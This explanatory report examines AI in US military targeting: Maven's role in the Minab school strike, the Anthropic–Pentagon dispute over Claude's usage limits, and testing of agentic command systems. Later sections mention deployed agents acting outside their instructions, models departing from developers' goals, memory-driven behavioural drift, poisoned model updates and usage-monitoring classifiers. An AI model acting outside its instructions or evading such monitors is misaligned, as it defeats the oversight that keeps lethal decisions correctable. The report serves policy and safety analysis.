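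In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But a smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, though this isn't how long each target received, because many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen many of the targets long before the war.

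CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. Supporting the claim would require a count of mistaken targets.

### Accuracy figures from 2024

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven's recognition models are old, from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated after the Minab strike. In that data, the models were correct roughly 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists several causes of trouble for the models, including snow, dense foliage, decoys, and deserts where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

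Out of 1,000 objects, the models would have mislabelled about 400 and the analysts about 160. These totals do not separate false positives, missed targets and errors such as labelling a tank as a truck, which pose very different risks to people nearby. Analysts also see less in fog, so the 30 per cent should not be compared with their 84 per cent. CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since the exercises but gives no new recognition rate. Image recognition can improve a lot in two years, so the current models may be much better, but a planner would still need a rate measured on the terrain in question.

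These numbers have little relevance to the Minab strike. The sky was clear that morning, and even a system that recognised buildings perfectly would have marked the school as a building without detecting that its users had changed.

### An entry that nobody corrected

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Sources disagree about when the two were separated. Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, which found that builders had finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. By 2018, a satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school was also easy to find online, with a website and a presence going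 back years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. A US official similarly told the Associated Press (AP) that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the staff who develop targets did not know. The Philadelphia Inquirer published AP's reconstruction of the attack as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

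The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Minab was therefore an ordinary case of a known weakness. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without changing its entry.

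The New York Times (2026) reported that when the war began, officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Satellite images taken after the strike show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres through the compound. That pattern fits a plan with a separate aim point for each building, including the school, better than it fits a stray missile. The school was probably hit because the target data were wrong, not because the weapon missed.

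### The checks before launch

Staff had several chances to find the error before launch. A fixed site like the Minab compound is a "deliberate" target, which planners select well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military leaders. Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images.

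That comparison was the best tool for finding a new wall, but no one would run it until a reviewer became suspicious, and a reviewer with an old file and one recent picture had little reason for suspicion. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison at Minab.

In an optional step called target vetting, staff also check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has established publicly whether the review included vetting.

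The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more serious allegation. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If the sources are right, commanders knew that some of their data were years out of date, even if they knew nothing about this school.

The Minab strike nominally had the redundant protections that the Pentagon's safety standard calls for: lawyers, reviewers and perhaps vetting. But these appear to have relied on the same database entry, so they were not independent.

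### The morning of the strike

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9.45 local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*. Staff at the school started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country would close.

The provincial governor said the school was attacked at 10.45. Witness accounts gathered by Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian harm, put the first missile strike between about 11.16 and 11.20. The witnesses' timing is more likely, because one mother remembered the teacher calling at 11 and the first social-media reports appeared shortly after 11.30. A teacher who survived said a second missile followed in less than a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said it hit the area of the prayer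 room, where staff had taken some pupils for shelter.

The number of weapons is also uncertain. Airwars reports that at least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy next to it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three hit the compound. Bloomberg's investigation identified the two that hit the school and its grounds as Tomahawks, American cruise missiles.

Estimates of the dead have come closer together as researchers have checked names:

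| Source | Dead | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168 | The figure that Iran's government still uses in its messaging |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver, a pharmacy technician and a foetus |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 names, of which 123 are children aged 13 or under |

Some Western accounts put the toll above 170, and one member of Congress cited 175. The Airwars minimum is the most reliable number because its researchers matched individuals to families and independent sources. It is also very close to the prosecutor's count, which was lower than the toll his government had publicised.

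### The case for blaming stale data

In March, anonymous officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. Anonymous officials who spoke to The New York Times that month also pointed to human error, of a kind common in wartime, and thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

The chronology supports them. The building's military label dated from its years as part of the base, and the analyst's correction was lost in 2019, long before planners used Maven at this scale. The compound was already on file, so planners did not need Maven's recognition models to find it. Albergotti notes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the school was a known, stationary site.

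Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. That is plausible for a program instructed to search the internet and compare old images with new ones, but it is less informative about the software Central Command actually had. Maven combined well over a hundred sources and included language models for reading documents, yet the school stayed on the target list. Either Maven could not flag the error or nobody had set it up to do so.

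### The case for blaming reliance on Maven

The second explanation came in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan's article lists outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI under time pressure as causes, though its headline says the Pentagon blamed AI. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not.

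This is an unusual form of automation bias. The Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted a false alarm, whereas these staff seem to have treated the absence of an alarm as a sign that the target was valid. How much confidence that absence justifies depends on what the software checks. Suppose one in 500 entries on a target list is a building that has become civilian. If a tool catches 90 per cent of such entries, an entry that passes without a warning has about a one in 5,000 chance of being wrong. If the tool doesn't check for changes of use, the chance is still one in 500.

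The pace of the campaign also matters, because striking more targets makes a mistake more likely even if Maven introduced no errors of its own. If one entry in 500 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets has an 18 per cent chance of hitting at least one civilian building by mistake. For 1,000 targets, the chance is 86 per cent and the expected number of mistakes is two. Lawfare makes this argument in general terms, as does Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which describes AI as amplifying existing failures.

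If commanders had worked through the same 1,000 targets over ten days, the expected number of mistakes would still have been two, unless staff had used the extra time to check the targets against information from outside the database. The earlier reviews of the Minab building suggest that extra time alone might not have led to a correction, because staff carried them out in peacetime and still left the entry unchanged.

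The two explanations are compatible, since bad data put the school on the list and weak checking left it there. The first has more support, because several news organisations have reported the old entry and the lost note from different sources. The claim about what staff expected of Maven comes from unnamed officials. Some of them may prefer to blame a contractor's software, just as people close to the software may prefer to blame the data. The claim is quite believable given how people behave with automation elsewhere, but no one has published the instructions or messages that would confirm it. If CNN's sources are right, the failure was simpler, and commanders went ahead after hearing that the data were old.

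### The civilian-protection staff

By Bloomberg's count, the Pentagon had cut the staff of its civilian-harm units by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts also stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. ProPublica reports that Bryant lost his job in those cuts, so he has a personal stake in the argument. The Pentagon's Inspector General, a more detached critic, reported in May 2026 that the department had systematically failed to carry out its civilian-harm policy, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

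A full team of ten, whose job included looking for schools, would have had time to catch the error, because planners had kept the target list for years. If it took half an hour to compare each target with recent images and public maps, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about a working week, with 50 hours of work per person. One person would need 500 hours.

However, Congress had ordered the centre's creation in late 2022, yet the school was still missing from the targeting files when the cuts came. Bryant himself said that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there. The cuts removed a chance, probably a good one, to catch the mistake, but nobody can show that the old team would have caught it.

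The shortage of skilled people also began earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Software that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 is very attractive to an organisation short of targeting staff, which is one reason to worry that too few skilled people will be left to check the results.

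### Palantir's reply and the new checks

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Dataconomy reports that when the BBC had earlier asked about responsibility, a Palantir executive said, "That's not our role".

The company, as the designer, determines what users see when they choose what to attack, although it did not write the database entry and its customer makes the choice. For a fixed target, the equivalent of putting altitude on the Vincennes's large display would be to show, next to the button that orders the strike, the date when someone last confirmed what the building was for.

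Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) had reported on the company's focus on civilian protection. The new functions show that such a check was feasible within months of the strike, but they don't prove that the old version was defective, since companies improve products for many reasons.

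How well such a program works will depend on which sources it can search. The official entry for Minab may have been internally consistent, in which case a program that searched only that database would have found nothing to flag. It would have needed the analyst's 2019 note, newer images or a public source. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. This would take little work. If the program wrongly flagged one military site in 20, a list of 1,000 would produce about 50 false flags, which people could review in 25 hours at half an hour each.

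An enemy could abuse the same check by registering a missile depot online as a kindergarten, so flagged targets should go to a person for review instead of being deleted automatically. There is also a risk that staff will rely on the new functions as some reportedly relied on the old version. Palantir could reduce this risk by telling at least its military users how many known outdated entries the functions miss in tests.

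### A finished report that stayed with Central Command

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted a first version of the report in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, and Central Command then held on to it. In late June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Around the same time, President Donald Trump said he had not read it and did not think the United States was responsible.

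On 15 October, more than seven months after the strike, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month.

The delay matters for safety as well as for the families, because other commands use Maven and the same databases, and they cannot correct a fault that nobody has described to them. Senator Tim Kaine's July letter, published by his office (2026), lists what an accident investigator would want to know: how analysts report concerns about a target, what review follows, and why the school stayed on the list for years. Kaine wrote that American intelligence had warned that the building should come off the list. The press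 has reported something weaker, that an analyst recorded changes or identified a school. Only the original note could settle whether officials ignored a warning or never saw an observation.

That difference also matters legally. International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Amnesty International USA argues that the Pentagon, with far better intelligence than any outside group, should have collected and verified the information that revealed the school. According to Erfan, the UN has found that the attack probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. An honest mistake about a building is not automatically a crime, so whether the strike was one depends heavily on what the planners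 knew and which checks they chose to skip.

### Strikes with no record of the software's part

Even a candid report may not establish what Maven contributed, because the military does not reliably record it. This problem came to light through the earlier death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed al-Rawi, who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a missile hit it.

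Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part. A military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The first answer is almost no evidence that AI was not used, because nobody kept the record that would show it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the targeting technology.

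Without such records, nobody can tell whether the software makes strikes safer or more dangerous. Suppose a force carries out 10,000 strikes, half of them with AI assistance, and 100 hit the wrong target. If 90 of those mistakes came from the assisted strikes, the software needs urgent attention, but if ten did, the force should probably use it more. Investigators could not distinguish these cases if the files didn't record whether the software was used.

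A yes-or-no entry would have been useful in 2024 but is much less useful now. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so there are hardly any unassisted strikes to compare them with. Investigators would need to know which function staff used, because a model that first proposed a target, a program that ranked an old entry near the top and a tool that only suggested a missile could each contribute to a mistaken strike, and each would need a different fix. The record should also include the age of the images, any warnings on the screen, the name of the person who confirmed the target and how long that person spent on it.

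Most of this information already passes through the platform, so storing it should be far easier than building the platform was. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth whether anyone had used Maven to identify the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* notes that the investigation could address their questions, but it can do so only if Central Command kept the logs.

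## Language models in military systems: the Anthropic dispute

Palantir built Maven for planning attacks, so its engineers knew roughly what users would do with each screen. The developer of a general-purpose language model knows much less. The same copy of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, can draft a memo, summarise a week of intelligence reports or rank a list of targets, depending on what the user requests. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two possible uses of Claude, and the dispute over Anthropic's attempt to limit what the military does with its model went to court.

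### One model in four categories

On the Pentagon's scales for software control and severity, a single language model would rank roughly as follows:

| Use of the model | Control category | Severity | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a memo about leave | 5 | Negligible | 5 |
| Summarises reports on damaged equipment | 4 | Marginal | 4 |
| Ranks targets for an officer to approve | 3 | Catastrophic | 2 |
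| Sends a firing command that nobody reviews | 1 | Catastrophic | 1 |

The launcher recogniser also had more than one role, but engineers chose the role when they built the drone or the analyst's screen. A language model's role can change from one request to the next. An officer who has asked for a summary of ten sites can then ask which to hit first, and the safety staff who approved a summarising tool may never hear about it. If they ranked the model by its worst possible use, it would need the full index 1 analysis, which is probably impossible for a neural network, before anyone could use it for memos. Ranking it by its most common use would ignore the dangerous ones.

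Part of the answer is to rank the system around the model. A model with no connection to a weapon can't fire one. The risk rises when engineers connect a model to databases and other programs so that it can work as an agent, carrying out a series of steps without a new instruction for each. Access controls can keep an agent away from fire control, but they don't stop a model from giving advice about targets, because a request for such advice is text like any other.

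The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically. The company also couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitor gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. A written rule for users would fall near the bottom of the Pentagon's own ranking of safeguards, with procedures and training.

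### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

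Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to surveillance mainly on grounds of liberty, arguing that AI can assemble scattered, legally bought records into a picture of anyone's life and that the law has not caught up. His objection on weapons was mostly about reliability. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but wrote, without giving an error rate, that the leading AI systems of the day were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said he had offered the Pentagon joint research to improve the AI systems and that it had not accepted.

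Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use". At a meeting on 24 February, by Anthropic's undisputed account, he called its concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

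Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, also said the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might disagree because they defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that wording in a late compromise draft would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

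On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower and covered procurement for national security systems. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

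### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows "all lawful purposes", but the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic's restriction applied regardless of law or policy, whereas this clause depends on them. If none of these requires human control over a weapon, the clause doesn't stop OpenAI's model from directing it independently.

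OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it, so a later change could not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and American contract law that this appears to be wrong. The question became practical in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

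OpenAI backs up the wording with other safeguards. It runs its models only in the cloud, controls its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and has staff with security clearances working on the project. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That argument is good for a jammed drone in its last few hundred metres but weaker for target selection, since a model in a data centre could pick targets for a hundred drones before any of them took off. Protection against that use depends on the classifiers and the staff, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the share of forbidden requests that the classifiers miss. Even so, these safeguards give OpenAI a chance of noticing a breach, which Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov.

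### Who should set the limit

Anthropic's case rests on the claim that the people who trained and tested a model have the best idea of where it fails. In an email of 15 January, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he was not second-guessing its operations. A lawful use may still be beyond what a model can do, and users who are satisfied with the model may not realize this. Anthropic told the court that government users had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, but that feedback came from jobs such as analysis and planning, so it is poor evidence of how well the model would choose whom to kill.

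The government argues that responsibility for the use of force should lie with a president whom voters can remove, not with the directors of a software company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Limits that look clear in a contract can also be hard to interpret in war. A turret that shoots down drones without an order for each shot might count as lethal autonomous warfare or as ordinary air defence, and a commander can't wait for lawyers to decide. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) stresses the operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. If five suppliers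 each set their own red lines, planners would have to keep track of all of them.

The two sides were closer than their language suggested. Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government has the better argument about who decides on a given attack, but the developer's is stronger on whether a model is fit for a role. Still, a developer's word is weak evidence without figures to support it, especially since the company profits when customers trust its products. The two sides could have agreed to a limit that would be lifted once the model passed a stated test. This would have addressed the reliability objection better than an open-ended ban or a promise to allow all lawful uses. It would not have settled the surveillance question, which is about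 what the state should be allowed to do.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. The early rulings split. MeriTalk reported that by April Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

The government changed its security argument during the California case. In a memo of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might "drift" over time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed, and that a deployed model does not change on its own. Each update is a complete new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued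 that the real danger was a deliberately poisoned update. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation was arbitrary, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national-security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling let the Pentagon keep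 removing Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The rulings differ less on the technology than on how far to trust Anthropic. The fear about Claude's design concerns future versions, so it is compatible with the finding that Anthropic can't access the deployed ones. Claude's unreliability also supported arguments on both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given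 much the same reason for keeping the model out of autonomous weapons. In California, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the judges' concern applies equally to any replacement the Pentagon buys.

### The contract rules in NSPM-11

Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June, before either court had given its final ruling. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The wording is unclear about whether approval would excuse only modification or everything on the list. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI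 Memo Gets Right* reads approval as applying to disabling and degrading too. OpenAI uses classifiers to prevent certain uses, which the memorandum forbids if approval excuses only modification, but allows for as long as the government approves if it excuses everything on the list.

Claude Gov already met most of this requirement, because Anthropic had no way to switch it off. Another provision seems more relevant to the company's written limits. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as testing or operational needs, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the provision as targeting companies that repeatedly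 limit government use. The text is vaguer and doesn't mention usage limits, so a supplier can't tell whether proposing a red line in negotiations would count as such conduct.

The ban on disabling has a good safety reason. An air-defence crew whose software stopped during an attack could die, and an enemy who broke into the supplier could use any off switch the supplier had. But developers sometimes discover faults after delivery. If one found that its model misread a common type of report, the quickest remedy might be to withdraw the model, which under the memorandum would require the government's agreement. That requirement is reasonable, since a sudden withdrawal can also do harm, but the public text sets no procedure or deadline for handling a developer's warning about a fault. The order to bring in models from several suppliers should help, because a force could switch to another model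 while engineers examined the faulty one.

Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Congress should set the limits. A statute would answer the objection that nobody elected the supplier, and it would bind every company and every later defence secretary. It still wouldn't show whether a model is reliable. The White House defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and for a language model those conditions include anything a user might type.

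### Errors that build up

Amodei was judging the models of February 2026. Developers have released stronger ones since, so an old model's error rate is a poor guide to a new model's. The ways language models fail have changed less than how often they fail, and some of these failures matter more in a command post than in an office.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers, and one successful test doesn't show that the next will succeed. If an agent misjudges a given scenario once in 200 runs, a tester who repeats the scenario 20 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no errors. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adds that statistics gathered on single answers don't apply directly to an agent, because each output becomes the input to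 the next step.

Invented facts are a particular danger in such a chain. The outdated entry for the school in Minab was at least in a database, where someone could have checked its age. If a model summarising fifty reports adds a launcher that none of them mentions, an officer can discover the error only by reading the reports that the summary was meant to replace. If no one notices, the next step may be to plan a strike on the launcher.

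A model's stated confidence is a safeguard only if somebody has checked it against results. Suppose a model labels 1,000 identifications as 90 per cent certain, but only 700 are right. A commander who made 90 per cent the threshold for action would expect 100 errors and get 300.

Small error rates also multiply. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the chance that a whole task succeeds is the chance of success at one step raised to the power of the number of steps:

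| Success at each step | Whole task, 40 steps | Whole task, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 82% |

With a tenfold improvement per step, long tasks that were hopeless a year earlier could become practical. The table underestimates the reliability of agents that catch and repair their own mistakes. It can also overestimate reliability, because an agent that starts from the wrong village may do everything afterwards correctly, and its plan will look consistent to anyone who checks the later steps.

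The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that language models can give answers that depart from their developers' goals, and that this risk grows when the models act with little supervision. In 2026, AI developers reported that some agents had acted outside their instructions. This evidence does not show how often an agent in a military headquarters would fail, and that rate is difficult to measure.

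### Testing an agent for command and control

The Pentagon launched one such system, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In an August paper, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence current testing methods could give in systems of this kind. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and interviewed experts, but did not test any particular agent.

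The paper organises the problem as an assurance case, which uses evidence and a structured argument to support a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim might be that an agent never recommends a site without a recent image, and the evidence might be 500 runs on recorded exercises in which it never did. The argument then has to explain why an agent that behaved well in the exercises will do so in a war. The paper finds that, for agents, this argument is the weak part of the case. A programme can complete every required test and still provide little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

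Established testing methods depend on eight assumptions that agents undermine. One is that testers can define the range of possible inputs and behaviour well enough for a sample to represent it. But an agent chooses its own sources and tools, and may hand work to other agents that joined the system after the test. Another is that the system stays the same. Michael was wrong to fear that a deployed model would drift, but the concern is partly justified for an agent that keeps a memory. As its notes build up over a few weeks, it becomes a different system from the one tested, without any announced change. Agents working together can also fail in ways that none of them did alone.

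Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe. They think more mature methods could support narrower claims. They derive ten of these, covering how well testers can specify the system, whether it stays stable and how its parts work together. A force could define a limited mission and test the agent within it. Testers could score the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer, so that a correct recommendation based on an invented report would count as a failure. They could also repeat each scenario and report how much the results vary. Engineers could turn some limits into rules that software enforces while the agent runs.

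Some of the evidence can come only from use. The paper therefore treats approval as an ongoing decision for commanders, supported by gradual introduction, monitoring for changes in the agent's behaviour or goals, and new baseline measurements. Where no evidence is available, it recommends naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty and setting conditions under which the approval lapses. This is sensible, but it means a force learns about some failures during operations, when they can kill people. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that drafts supply plans. If the agent ranks targets, the force could first run it alongside human staff without acting on the results.

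The largest gap is human supervision. The paper identifies it as one of the assumptions under strain, because agents work faster than people can follow and leave less time to step in, but does not assess whether it can be tested. Testing it would require experiments on operators, which the reviewed practices don't cover. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, because judging whether an officer trusts an agent too much depends on knowing how often the agent is right. Agent Network is supposed to leave the choice between its options to commanders, so its safety depends heavily on human supervision.

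## Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

An agent that ranks targets badly could cause a wrongful strike, but a false warning of nuclear attack could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people if a president believes it. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less, so leaders may have to decide before anyone has found the fault. The best-known false alarms, in 1979, 1980 and 1983, came from computers and satellites that did not use machine learning. People caught all of them, mostly by checking evidence that the fault had not affected.

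### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a display at the warning centre of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In an explanation written for President Jimmy Carter and forwarded by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown attributed the warning to a simulated attack, meant for testing, that had got into the live system. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

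Staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the alarm was false. But some sensors sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Within 60 seconds, officers there noticed something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles. An emergency conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

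The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD had meanwhile launched ten fighters and that the president's airborne command post took off without him. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had done so. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he had reason to reassure the president.

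The next alarms had a different cause, and Brown's memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes three of them. The first, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. On 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200, and in under two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly landed.

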